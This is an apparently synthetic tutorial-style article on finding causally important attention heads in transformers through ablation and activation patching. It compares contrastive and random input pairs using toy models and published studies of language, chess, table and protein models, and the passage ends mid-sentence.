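# Finding the attention heads that cause a model's output: ablation and patching on contrastive input pairs

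## What is an attention head, and how is its effect on an output measured?

Ablation and activation patching are methods for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given output. They come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Ablation means removing one part's output and measuring how much the network's answer changes. Activation patching means replacing that output with the same part's output on another input. Researchers often apply both methods to attention heads, small units that every transformer contains in large numbers. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and are also used for images, chess positions and tables.

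GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that many experiments still use, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Llama 3.2 3B, which is also small by current standards, has 672. When a change to the input changes the answer, the activity of many heads changes too, including heads that play no part in producing the answer. Researchers therefore cannot identify the heads that produce the answer by looking at activity alone.

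### From tokens to logits

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each of which occupies one position. In a text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In a chess model, the positions can be the squares of the board. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small) and then passes these vectors through its layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

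*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention heads and MLPs as reading from a running vector at each token position and adding their results to it, without overwriting it. The paper calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything earlier heads and MLPs have added.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. To compare two answers, researchers usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. With the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", that could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Exponentiating the difference gives the ratio of the two probabilities. At +3, the model gives "Paris" about 20 times the probability of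 "Rome" (e³ ≈ 20), at 0 the two are equally likely, and at −3 "Rome" is about 20 times as likely as "Paris".

The logit difference suits transformers because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so every vector that a head adds shifts the logit difference by some amount, and the shifts add up. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to the method, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this measure most when several measures disagree, partly because of this additivity. The additivity is exact only if we ignore layer normalization, which rescales the stream by an amount that depends on everything in it.

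### Inside a head

A head does two separable things: it settles which positions to take information from, and it transforms what it takes. For the first, the head multiplies the residual stream at each position i by learned matrices to get a query vector q_i and a key vector k_i. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j is a score for how strongly i draws on j. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

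A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. In a GPT-style language model, j runs only over position i and the positions before it.

For the second, a third learned matrix gives each position a value vector v_j, and the head averages the value vectors using its attention weights:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

This z is the head's output before projection. It is short, 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, and has to grow back to the length of the residual stream before the layer can add it there. The output projection W_O does that. Most code joins the z vectors of all H heads end to end and multiplies the long result by W_O once, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues show that they are not. Cut W_O into one block per head, and the same product falls apart into a sum:

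W_O [z¹; z²; …; z^H] = W_O¹ z¹ + W_O² z² + … + W_O^H z^H

Each term on the right is one head's contribution to the residual stream, and the layer's attention output is nothing more than their total.

Suppose a toy layer has two heads, each with a single number as its z, and a residual stream of two numbers. Head 1 has z = 2 and the block (1, 0.5) of W_O, so it contributes (2, 1). Head 2 has z = 3 and the block (−1, 2), so it contributes (−3, 6). Together they add (−1, 7) to the stream. Setting Head 1's z to zero removes (2, 1). Setting the first number of the layer's total to zero would remove the first number of both heads' contributions. Huang (2026) found this mistake in working code and describes it in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. Interventions on a single head therefore belong before W_O.

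Because the stream is a sum, one can compute how much a head's contribution alone raises or lowers the logit difference. This measures only the head's direct effect on the output. Later layers also take their input from the stream, so an early head may matter only because later heads use what it added. Measuring these indirect effects requires changing the head's output and rerunning the rest of the model.

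### Why observation is not enough

Attention weights are easy to plot, but a high weight on the decisive word does not show that the head affects the answer. In the formulas above, the weight A_ij only scales the value vector v_j. If W_O maps that vector to a direction that no later layer and no relevant logit depends on, the answer will not change even if the head puts all its weight on the decisive word.

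In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that takes a table of labeled rows and a new row, and predicts the new row's missing value. The version they studied has 18 layers, each with three heads that carry information between blocks of columns. In one experiment, every row held three random numbers a, b and c, and the target was a·b + c. For each head, they computed the entropy of its attention weights, scaled so that 0 means all the weight is on one block and 1 means it is spread evenly. They also removed each head in turn and recorded how far the prediction shifted, in standard deviations (σ).

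In the first layer, Heads 0 and 2 were equally selective, each with an entropy of 0.22. Removing Head 2 from that layer shifted the prediction by 0.076σ, reportedly about five times the effect of any other combination of head and layer, while removing Head 0 did almost nothing. The effect of removing Head 2 was 0.078σ with 64 rows and 0.076σ with 512, so it was not specific to one sample.

Gupta and colleagues' result shows that a head's importance can't be inferred from its selectivity. It doesn't show whether Head 0 attended to the same block as Head 2 or to an irrelevant one, because entropy measures only how narrowly a head attends, and they did not plot which blocks the two heads picked. In an appendix, they also write that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. Their second dataset, which has 50 columns, fits poorly with the claim that it is necessary.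 Head 1's entropy never fell below 0.63 at the layers they list, yet its largest ablation effect (0.035σ) exceeded that of the selective Head 0 (0.023σ).

The dispute over attention weights dates to *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which showed, mainly in recurrent networks, not transformers, that very different attention weights could give nearly the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the network that computes them, and that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

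Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied the same question in language models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a constant to the attention scores of function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) in every head, before the softmax. At the strongest setting, attention to those tokens rose by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and seemed to get worse in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. In OPT-1.3B, they improved in some cases and worsened in others, for a net effect near zero. These results are weakened by the fact that they confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also changed all heads at once, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of any single head.

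Another way of observing a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a head's output or from the residual stream. If the probe succeeds, the fact is decodable at that point. But a probe can recover a fact that nothing later in the model depends on, and it can miss a fact that later parts of the model use.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers, two layers with one head each, on strings of nested brackets, a task where the right answer and the way to reach it are fully known. To close a bracket correctly, the model needs the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could recover the depth of nesting from the residual stream. On harder versions of the task, the correlation with the true depth was about 0.67, but deleting the directions that carried this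 information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, where 1 would be a total loss. Blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 0.014.

So here attention to the decisive position did produce the answer. A plot of the attention weights would have shown the right position, but the plot alone could not have shown that this case was like TabPFN's Head 2 rather than its Head 0. The null result for depth also needs care, because when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found signs that depth and distance help steer where the head attends. Information that looks unused may affect the output through a route that the first intervention didn't change.

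In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) report that probes can miss activations that affect a model's output and can also flag activations that don't. They studied positions rather than heads, in an image transformer that counts objects. In the final layers, probes on the image patches that held objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in activations from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, even though swapping changed the prediction from 1 to 2. They tentatively suggest that the model takes its prediction from one dedicated position, and that by the last layers attention no longer carries information from the patches to that position.

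*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates evidence that information is present at a head from evidence that a task needs the head. In three larger language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, a classifier used the outputs of five selected heads to identify which family of tasks a prompt belonged to, with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.93. Quirke treats this as a description of what is present at those heads. To test whether a task needs them, Quirke removed them in a separate experiment and measured the damage.

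### The procedure, step by step

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how such doubts led researchers from plotting attention to intervening on heads. An early template for these interventions was causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias in language models. The treatment was a change to a prompt such as "The nurse said that", the outcome was the relative probability of two continuations, and the intermediate variable was a component inside the model.

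Activation patching keeps that logic. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the routine, which for attention heads looks like this:

1. Choose two inputs that lead to different answers, say "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and an output measure, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
2. Run one of them, the source input, and store the output z of every head at every position.
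3. Run the other, the destination input, without touching anything, and note the output measure.
4. Run the destination input again. When the computation reaches the head under test, overwrite its z with the stored one. All later layers then compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
5. Read the output measure again and subtract the value from step 3.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other head, and the whole routine for many pairs, and average.

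The two inputs should have the same number of tokens, or the stored vectors will be inserted at the wrong positions. The terms "source" and "destination" can be confusing because they refer to whole runs in patching, whereas papers on attention use them for the positions a head reads information from and writes it to.

For GPT-2 small, the routine takes 146 runs per pair, one for each of the 144 heads and two of the unmodified model. This takes little compute by current standards. Huang's main run on GPT-2 small, which ablated all 144 heads and tested the results against controls, took 199 seconds on a single Apple processor without a GPU.

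Ablation needs no source input because it replaces the head's z with an uninformative value, such as zero or the head's average over a dataset. Patching can go in either direction between the clean input, which yields the answer under study, and its counterpart, the corrupted input. Denoising copies a head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and noising does the reverse.

| Intervention | What replaces the head's output | Run that receives it | What the result tests |
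|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero or an average | Clean | Does the answer suffer without this head's output? |
| Noising | The head's output on the corrupted input | Clean | Does the answer depend on this head's output being the clean one? |
| Denoising | The head's output on the clean input | Corrupted | Is this head's clean output enough to bring back some of the answer? |

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Noising corrupts one head's output while the other heads still start from the clean input, whereas denoising restores one head's clean output while the others remain corrupted. A head can score high on one test and close to zero on the other.

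### The causal score and recovery

The causal score Δ is the output measure M after the intervention minus the same measure before it:

Δ = M(after) − M(before)

For denoising, "before" is the corrupted run. A Δ of 1.8 is hard to judge on its own, because it could be most of the distance between two answers or a small part of it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore divide it by the gap between the clean and the corrupted run, where LD stands for logit difference:

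recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

This example uses invented numbers for the prompts above. The logit difference is +3 on the clean input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and −3 on the corrupted input, "The Colosseum is in". When a researcher copies one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, the logit difference rises to −1.2. The patch changes the logit difference by Δ = −1.2 − (−3) = 1.8. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 3 − (−3) = 6, so recovery is 1.8 / 6 = 0.30.

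If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, the patch raises the probability of "Paris" from about 5% to about 23%, compared with 95% in the clean run. The model still answers "Rome", so a measure that counted only correct answers would show no effect from this head.

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean logit difference. Most values fall in between, but the formula also allows values below 0 or above 1. In the 50-column experiment on TabPFN, patching Head 1 in the last layer gave a recovery of −25.5%, which means that putting the head's clean output into a corrupted run moved the prediction further from the clean one.

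Recovery is also unreliable when its denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted predictions, is small. Gupta and colleagues found that one way of corrupting those tables produced an average gap of about −0.05, while another produced −1.81. Some recovery percentages computed with the smaller gap looked impressive but changed from one random seed to the next, so they dropped that corruption from the analysis.

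A head's recovery score measures the effect of replacing that head's output alone and then running the rest of the model. A recovery of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that the head contributes 30% of the total effect. Scores for whole layers can't be read as shares either. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the entire residual stream after a layer with its clean version, recovery was close to 100% at each of the 18 layers, so the 18 scores can't be shares of one total.

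The sign of a head's effect depends on the intervention and the order of subtraction. With "after minus before", a head that supports the clean answer has a positive Δ under denoising, because its clean output pulls the corrupted run towards that answer, and a negative Δ under ablation and noising, which remove that support. Zhang and Nanda use this order. Huang subtracts the ablated value from the baseline, as do Gupta and colleagues, so a helpful head scores above zero. Huang's five strongest heads on a word-copying task have a mean effect of 0.412 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of log-probability), which becomes −0.412 under "after minus before". The sections that follow use "after minus before" for all signed scores and note where a paper used the opposite order. The TabPFN ablation effects above are given without a sign because a higher or lower predicted number is neither better nor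 worse in itself.

### What "causal" means here

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, such as a head's activity differing when the answer differs. Attention plots and probes provide only this kind of evidence. The middle rung covers interventions, such as changing the answer by overwriting a head's output. The top rung covers counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened on one particular input under an intervention that nobody carried out. Ablation and patching reach the middle rung, so they support claims about how a specified edit changes a chosen measure over a set of prompts.

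Changing a single attention head's output gives unusually good evidence of its effect. A researcher can run the same input through the same weights twice, changing only that head's output by hand, so any difference at the end is due to the change. A doctor can't make this comparison, because the same patient can't both take a drug and go without it at the same time. For interventions that have actually been run, a hidden common cause can't explain the difference.

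Joshi and colleagues point out that changing a behavior by ablating a group of heads does not establish that the group is the behavior's unique source. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) write that a stronger claim assumes that the patched parts cover all the routes to the output, that patching does not activate a normally inactive route, and that the output measure captures the property of interest. They checked ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, though the sample was small and hand-picked. A second check of 30 papers also found none, but its two coders worked from titles and abstracts, where such a section would be unlikely to appear.

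The worked case shows only that, in this model, copying this head's output from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt moves the logit difference by 1.8. It doesn't show whether the head carries the identity of the landmark, the city it stands in, or some accidental difference between the two phrases, because the prompts differ in all of these ways.

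## Why compare random input pairs with pairs that differ in one position?

Activation patching can detect a head only if the head's output differs between the two inputs. If the output is the same on both, the patch replaces a vector with an identical one and Δ is zero, however much the model's output depends on that head. The choice of input pair therefore determines which heads can have a nonzero Δ.

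Heimersheim and Nanda show this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations reflect several facts about the prompt at once, including that it is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence concerns a location. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies the parts of the model that track the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies those that process the landmark. To find the parts that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves, they suggest using two prompts about it, one completed by its city and the other by its country.

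The two inputs in a contrastive pair differ in one position or one property and are otherwise the same, so only heads that transmit that difference can get a nonzero score. To make a random pair, a researcher draws two inputs independently from the same distribution. These inputs usually differ in many ways, so a head can get a nonzero score for any reason the output depends on it, but the score doesn't reveal the reason.

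### A toy model with three heads

Suppose an input has four slots, x1 to x4, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The output is a single number, which can stand for a logit difference. The model has three heads:

- Head A adds 2·x3 to the output.
- Head B adds 1.5·x1 to the output.
- Head C writes x3 into the residual stream, but in a direction that has no effect on the output.

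The output is therefore 2·x3 + 1.5·x1, and slots 2 and 4 do nothing.

Patching head A replaces the destination's x3 with the source's, so Δ = 2·(x3 in the source − x3 in the destination). The two values agree in half of all random pairs, giving a Δ of 0, and differ in the other half, giving a Δ of +4 or −4. The mean absolute Δ is therefore 2.0. For head B, the absolute Δ is 3 in half of the pairs and 0 in the rest, so the mean is 1.5. For head C, Δ is 0 on every pair.

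| Mean absolute Δ | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pairs that differ only in slot 3 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs that differ only in slot 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The activations of heads A and C both change on every pair that differs only in slot 3, so comparing activations alone can't show which head affects the output.

The random pairs show that A and B both matter, but not which slot each uses. The contrastive pairs show this one slot at a time, so a researcher who tried only slot 3 would have found A and concluded that B was irrelevant.

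In this toy model, a head's score on random pairs equals its score on contrastive pairs multiplied by the chance that two random inputs differ in the relevant slot. That chance is ½ here, but it can be lower. If x3 were +1 in 95% of inputs, only 9.5% of random pairs would differ in slot 3 (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Head A's score on random pairs would then fall to 0.38, about a quarter of head B's, even though head A itself hadn't changed. Its score on contrastive pairs would still be 4.0.

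### Why signed scores can average to zero

The table uses absolute values because signed scores would cancel when averaged. When a random pair differs in slot 3, the source is as likely to have the +1 as the −1, so head A's Δ is +4 as often as −4, and its mean is 0. The same happens to head B. A head with a large effect on the output would then look no different from head C.

Before averaging signed scores, researchers need a rule for which input in each pair is the source. For pairs that differ only in slot 3, the source could always be the input with x3 = +1. Every Δ for head A is then +4, so their mean is also +4.

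With random pairs, the rule for choosing the source affects the result. Suppose the source is always the input with the higher output. Head A's mean signed score is then 2.0, the same as its mean absolute score. Head B's is 0.75, half its mean absolute score, because patching B sometimes moves the output away from the source's. For example, if the source has x3 = +1 and x1 = −1, its output is 0.5, and if the destination has x3 = −1 and x1 = +1, its output is −0.5. Patching head B then changes the destination's output by −3. The absolute score measures how much the head's output matters, while this signed score measures how far it accounts for the difference between the two outputs. Either can be useful, but a paper has to state which it reports.

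In language models, researchers usually define the logit difference separately for each pair, as the clean answer's logit minus the corrupted answer's. This often orients the scores consistently across pairs. If researchers instead used "Paris" minus "Rome" for every pair, regardless of which city was the clean answer, the scores would cancel as they do in the toy model.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) recommends measures that can't cancel across examples, such as the average KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. But it also describes a case where cancellation helps. In questions like "Which animal is bigger, X or Y?", some parts of a model may simply favor the more common word. If the dataset also contains every question with "smaller" in place of "bigger", those parts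 help on one version and hurt on the other, so their contribution averages out. The researcher designs this dataset to cancel an unwanted effect, whereas unoriented random pairs also cancel the effects the researcher wants to measure.

### Reading the two scores together

| Score on random pairs | Score on contrastive pairs | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The output depends on the head, and the head transmits the property that changed. It may transmit others as well. |
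| High | Low | The output depends on the head for some other reason, as with head B when only slot 3 changes. |
| Low | High | The head transmits the property that changed, but random pairs rarely bring this out. |
| Low | Low | Neither kind of pair has revealed an effect. The head may be irrelevant, like head C, or another head may compensate for the patch. |

A head's score should be called high or low relative to other heads' scores on the same kind of pair. Scores tend to be larger on contrastive pairs because every pair contains the difference being studied, so we learn nothing about head A from its scoring 4.0 on contrastive pairs and 2.0 on random pairs.

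A head can score low on random pairs and high on contrastive pairs, even though random pairs vary everything, for several reasons. The property may vary too rarely across random pairs, as in the 95% example. Someone may have averaged signed scores without orienting the pairs. The head may be active only in a context that few random inputs contain, such as a list of worked examples. In denoising, the head's useful output may also be at a different position in the source than in the destination. Unrelated sentences seldom have their decisive word in the same place, so a patch at the sixth token may insert the head's output for a comma.

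A head that scores high on random pairs and low on contrastive ones usually carries information other than the fact that differs between the contrastive inputs. But a head that does carry that fact can also score this way if the input states the fact twice and the researcher changes only one mention.

### What the two inputs have in common

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", with numbers from 0 to 100 in place of N. The model tends to continue with another number, as in "20-30", and gives numbers a total probability of 88.1%. They replaced the output of each of the 144 heads in turn, in two ways. One replacement came from the same prompt with random noise added to the number's embedding, and the other from the same prompt with a different number.

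Heads 5.6 and 6.1 (written as layer.head, both counted from 0) stood out. The table shows the probability that the continuation is a number.

| Head replaced | Replacement from a noisy input | Replacement from another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads at once | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model recognize that the token before the hyphen is a number. Swapping 20 for 70 preserves this information because both are numbers. The researchers wanted the heads that use the value of N, so it was right to exclude these two. But someone using the same pairs to learn why a number follows at all would have missed two of the relevant heads.

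They call this account speculation, and the comparison does mix two effects of the noise. It removes the information that the token is a number, but it may also produce an embedding unlike any the network has encountered. Patching from a prompt with an ordinary word in place of the number would separate the two. Head 5.6 also doesn't only detect numbers. Among continuations that were numbers, swapping in another number changed the distribution slightly more (a KL divergence of 0.008) than the noise did (0.006).

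Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find heads that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not heads that establish that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer is a country, because those heads have the same output on both prompts. Without them, the model might not name a country at all.

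The narrower the distribution that random pairs come from, the more they share this weakness. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' pairs, any number could be paired with any other, but the rest of the text is fixed, so the pairs are random with respect to numbers and contrastive with respect to English text. If every prompt in a dataset asks for a country, random pairs from that dataset will also miss the heads that make the answer a country. Finding those heads requires either a wider distribution, with some prompts that ask for a person or a date, or ablation, which doesn't depend on a second input.

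### One changed token can change several properties

Researchers now commonly build corrupted prompts by changing clean ones as little as possible. *HydraHead* (2026) defines activation patching as requiring a minimal edit that alters the answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses such edits on all four of its tasks and keeps the number of tokens the same so that positions line up. But an edit that changes as few tokens as possible may still change several properties of the prompt at once.

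Heimersheim and Nanda list ways to corrupt the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The table gives the names in order of appearance, and the natural completions follow from them.

| Names | Natural completion | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John (clean) | Mary | |
| John and Alice … John | Alice | Where the model represents the names |
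| Alice and Mary … Alice | Mary | Where the model represents the names |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the recipient's, and whether it came first or second |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the recipient's, but not whether it came first or second |
| John and Mary … Alice | John or Mary | Whether any name is repeated |
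| Alice and Mary … John | Alice or Mary | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Alice or Bob | All relevant components |

The corruption "John and Mary … Mary" changes only one token, the final name, but this also changes who gives the milk, which name appears twice, who receives the milk, and whether the recipient's name comes first or second. A head that carries information about any one of these could score highly.

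"Mary and John … Mary" changes three tokens, but for some purposes it is the narrower comparison, because it changes the recipient from Mary to John while keeping the recipient's name second. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this corruption as leaving the roles of the names unchanged, which doesn't fit their own example. A researcher can use both corruptions to tell two kinds of head apart. A head that carries only the recipient's place in the order can score with "John and Mary … Mary" but not with "Mary and John … Mary", while a head that carries the recipient's name can score with both.

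They also split up a broad change in their invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". If random words replace both tokens, noising this head damages the answer but doesn't show which word the head depends on. Noising still damages the answer if only "Nobel" is replaced, because the head then copies a different word, but not if only "Peace" is replaced, because the head still copies "Nobel".

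According to *how to think about activation patching*, a blog post, if patching one head's output from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" flips the answer from Rome to Paris, this seems to be strong evidence that the head held the key information that the input was about the Eiffel Tower. But the head may instead have held the city, which an earlier layer could already have looked up. Patching into a prompt about the Colosseum's building material might help to separate the two possibilities, because that answer depends on the landmark and not on the city.

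### Keeping one property and changing the rest

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses pairs that separate an abstract rule from the words it applies to. Each prompt contains up to ten three-word examples, then the first two words of another. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The words are arbitrary, so the model can't rely on their meaning.

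To find heads that carry the rule, Wessel paired an ABA prompt with an ABB prompt that has the same answer. For example, if the ABA prompt ends in "pen, sky", the third word should be "pen". Swapping the first two words in every line gives an ABB prompt that ends in "sky, pen", where the third word should again be "pen". If a head carries the rule, copying its output from the ABA prompt into the ABB prompt should push the model towards "sky", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. The score is how much this raises the logit of "sky" relative to the logit of "pen". A head that only carries the word "pen" doesn't raise the score, because "pen" is the answer to both prompts.

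To find heads that retrieve the answer word, Wessel kept the rule and swapped the last two words. Both kinds of pair test the last position in the prompt, but they identify different heads. In Gemma 2-2B with ten examples, the top head on the rule pairs was L14H0 (head 0 in layer 14), with a mean Δ of 9.02, and the top head on the word pairs was L18H6, with 6.73. In Gemma and in Llama 3.1-8B, the two top-five lists had no head in common, whether the prompt had one, two, four or ten examples. In Qwen 3-4B, however, L24H31 was on both lists with four and with ten examples.

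A contrastive pair changes one property and keeps the rest, but Wessel also tried the reverse, keeping one property and changing the rest. Wessel copied the outputs of the rule heads from a prompt with ten examples (the donor) into a prompt with one. Both kinds of donor followed the same rule as the other prompt, but a matched donor also shared its words, while a shuffled donor used entirely different ones. If the heads carry only the rule, both donors should help equally.

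| Accuracy on ABA prompts with one example | No patch | Matched donor | Shuffled donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama, the shared words made no difference. The shuffled donor produced 69% of the matched donor's gain in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so the heads in those two models seem to carry both the rule and something about particular words. These figures come from patching a group of heads at once and counting correct answers, so we can't tell from them whether every head in the group carries both or some carry the rule and others the words.

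Wessel notes that contrastive pairs can reveal only heads whose output differs between the two rules, and may miss heads in early layers that support both. Patching all the heads found with these pairs raised Gemma's accuracy on one-example ABA prompts to 88%, compared with 99% when the model itself is given ten examples. Wessel thinks the missed heads probably explain the gap. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

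### Choosing pairs by their effect on the answer

A minimal change is harder to define in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network behind the chess engine Leela, which treats each of the 64 squares as a position and has 360 attention heads. They tested whether it looks ahead to future moves. They argue that a corrupted board very different from the clean one would change activations in many parts of the network, so patching would show nothing specific about look-ahead.

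They therefore made one small change at a time to each board. They added a pawn, removed a pawn, or moved another piece to an empty square, which usually gave a few hundred candidates. They then chose among the candidates with the help of a much smaller and weaker chess network:

1. They kept only changes that cut Leela's probability for the previously best move to below 10%.
2. They discarded changes that lowered the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2, since these often spoil the move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn attacking its target square.
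3. They discarded changes that made the position clearly better for the player, because these often just create a new and even stronger move.
4. From what was left, they picked the change that altered the weak network's choice of moves the least.

The resulting pairs differ in one pawn or one piece, but they isolate whatever Leela detects and the weak network misses. That may well be look-ahead, though Jenner and colleagues say only that the pairs make this more likely. It could also be a subtle pattern that a larger network detects without computing any future moves.

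Steps 1 to 3 also select pairs by their outcome, which affects the scores. Suppose the toy model's answer is "yes" when the output is positive and "no" when it is negative. Because head A's contribution is always larger than head B's, the answer depends only on x3. If a researcher keeps only the random pairs in which the answer flips, head A's mean absolute score doubles from 2.0 to 4.0, while head B's stays at 1.5. In pairs that differ only in slot 1, head B changes the output by 3 but the answer never flips, so the filter removes all of these pairs and head B gets no contrastive score.

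Such filters are common, with good reason, since recovery is unreliable when the corruption barely changes the prediction. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks trained on protein sequences, kept only sequences whose corrupted version changed the model's prediction. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses answer-changing edits to find components and answer-preserving edits, such as paraphrases, to test whether a finding survives a superficial change. The toy model suggests that this division is too strict for a continuous measure like the logit difference, because the pairs that reveal head B all preserve the answer.

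Filtering can remove most of the pairs. Wessel's study kept only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. With one example, Gemma got about 17% of ABA prompts right, so at most about a sixth of the rule pairs could pass, and the scores apply only to prompts the model could already solve. In a second task, with sequences of letters, one condition had no valid pairs with one example and only four with two. Wessel reports these counts, so readers can see how few pairs some of the scores are based on.

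Filtering also changed the mix of chess puzzles. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weak network didn't. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. This was true of 47% of the original collection. The head with the largest effect, L12H12, has a much smaller effect when the two squares differ, so its average effect over the filtered puzzles probably overstates its importance in chess puzzles generally.

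### The rest of the input

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines this variation more closely in the same network, also using small board changes that alter the best move. It groups the puzzles by which moves end on the same square and scores the heads separately for each group. When the opponent captures on the square where the player's first move ended and the player's next move goes elsewhere, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average. L12H12 mattered less in the other groups. When all three moves end on the same square, L11H10 and L11H13 mattered more. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the player's first move, no head had a strong effect.

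A head's contrastive score can thus depend on parts of the input that are the same in both members of the pair. For example, we can add a fourth head to the toy model. Head D writes 2·x3 to the output if x2 is +1, and nothing if x2 is −1. On pairs that differ only in slot 3, its absolute score is 4.0 if x2 is +1 in both inputs and 0 if x2 is −1 in both. A researcher whose inputs all had x2 = −1 would conclude that head D does not transmit slot 3.

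In text, the wording of a prompt can act as x2. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that models use different components for the same task when the template changes, even if people consider the templates equivalent. In one case, a set of components encouraged plural verbs in one sentence, but patching it in from another sentence made the model favor singular verbs.

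The usual remedy is to average over many templates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* objects that the number of possible templates is unlimited, so a complete account of the components behind a task may be impossible. This objection applies to claims about a whole task, but less to a claim about one head on a stated set of templates, provided that the researcher also reports the scores for each template. Those scores are needed because head D's average of 2.0 doesn't show that its score is always either 4.0 or 0.

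### Scoring the same heads on several kinds of pair

There is no standard procedure for scoring the same heads on both random and contrastive pairs. Most studies use only one way of building pairs. A few compare several, but none of the studies below does so in quite the way the toy model suggests.

Pomerants and colleagues come closest to this comparison. Their models fill in a hidden amino acid in a protein that contains two identical or similar copies of a segment, and the second copy reveals the answer. They corrupted the second copy in four ways: replacing every amino acid with its most similar alternative, replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffling their order, and masking them all. For each corruption, they ranked the model's heads and MLPs with a fast approximation to patching, then counted how many of the top-ranked components were needed to keep 85% of the model's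 performance.

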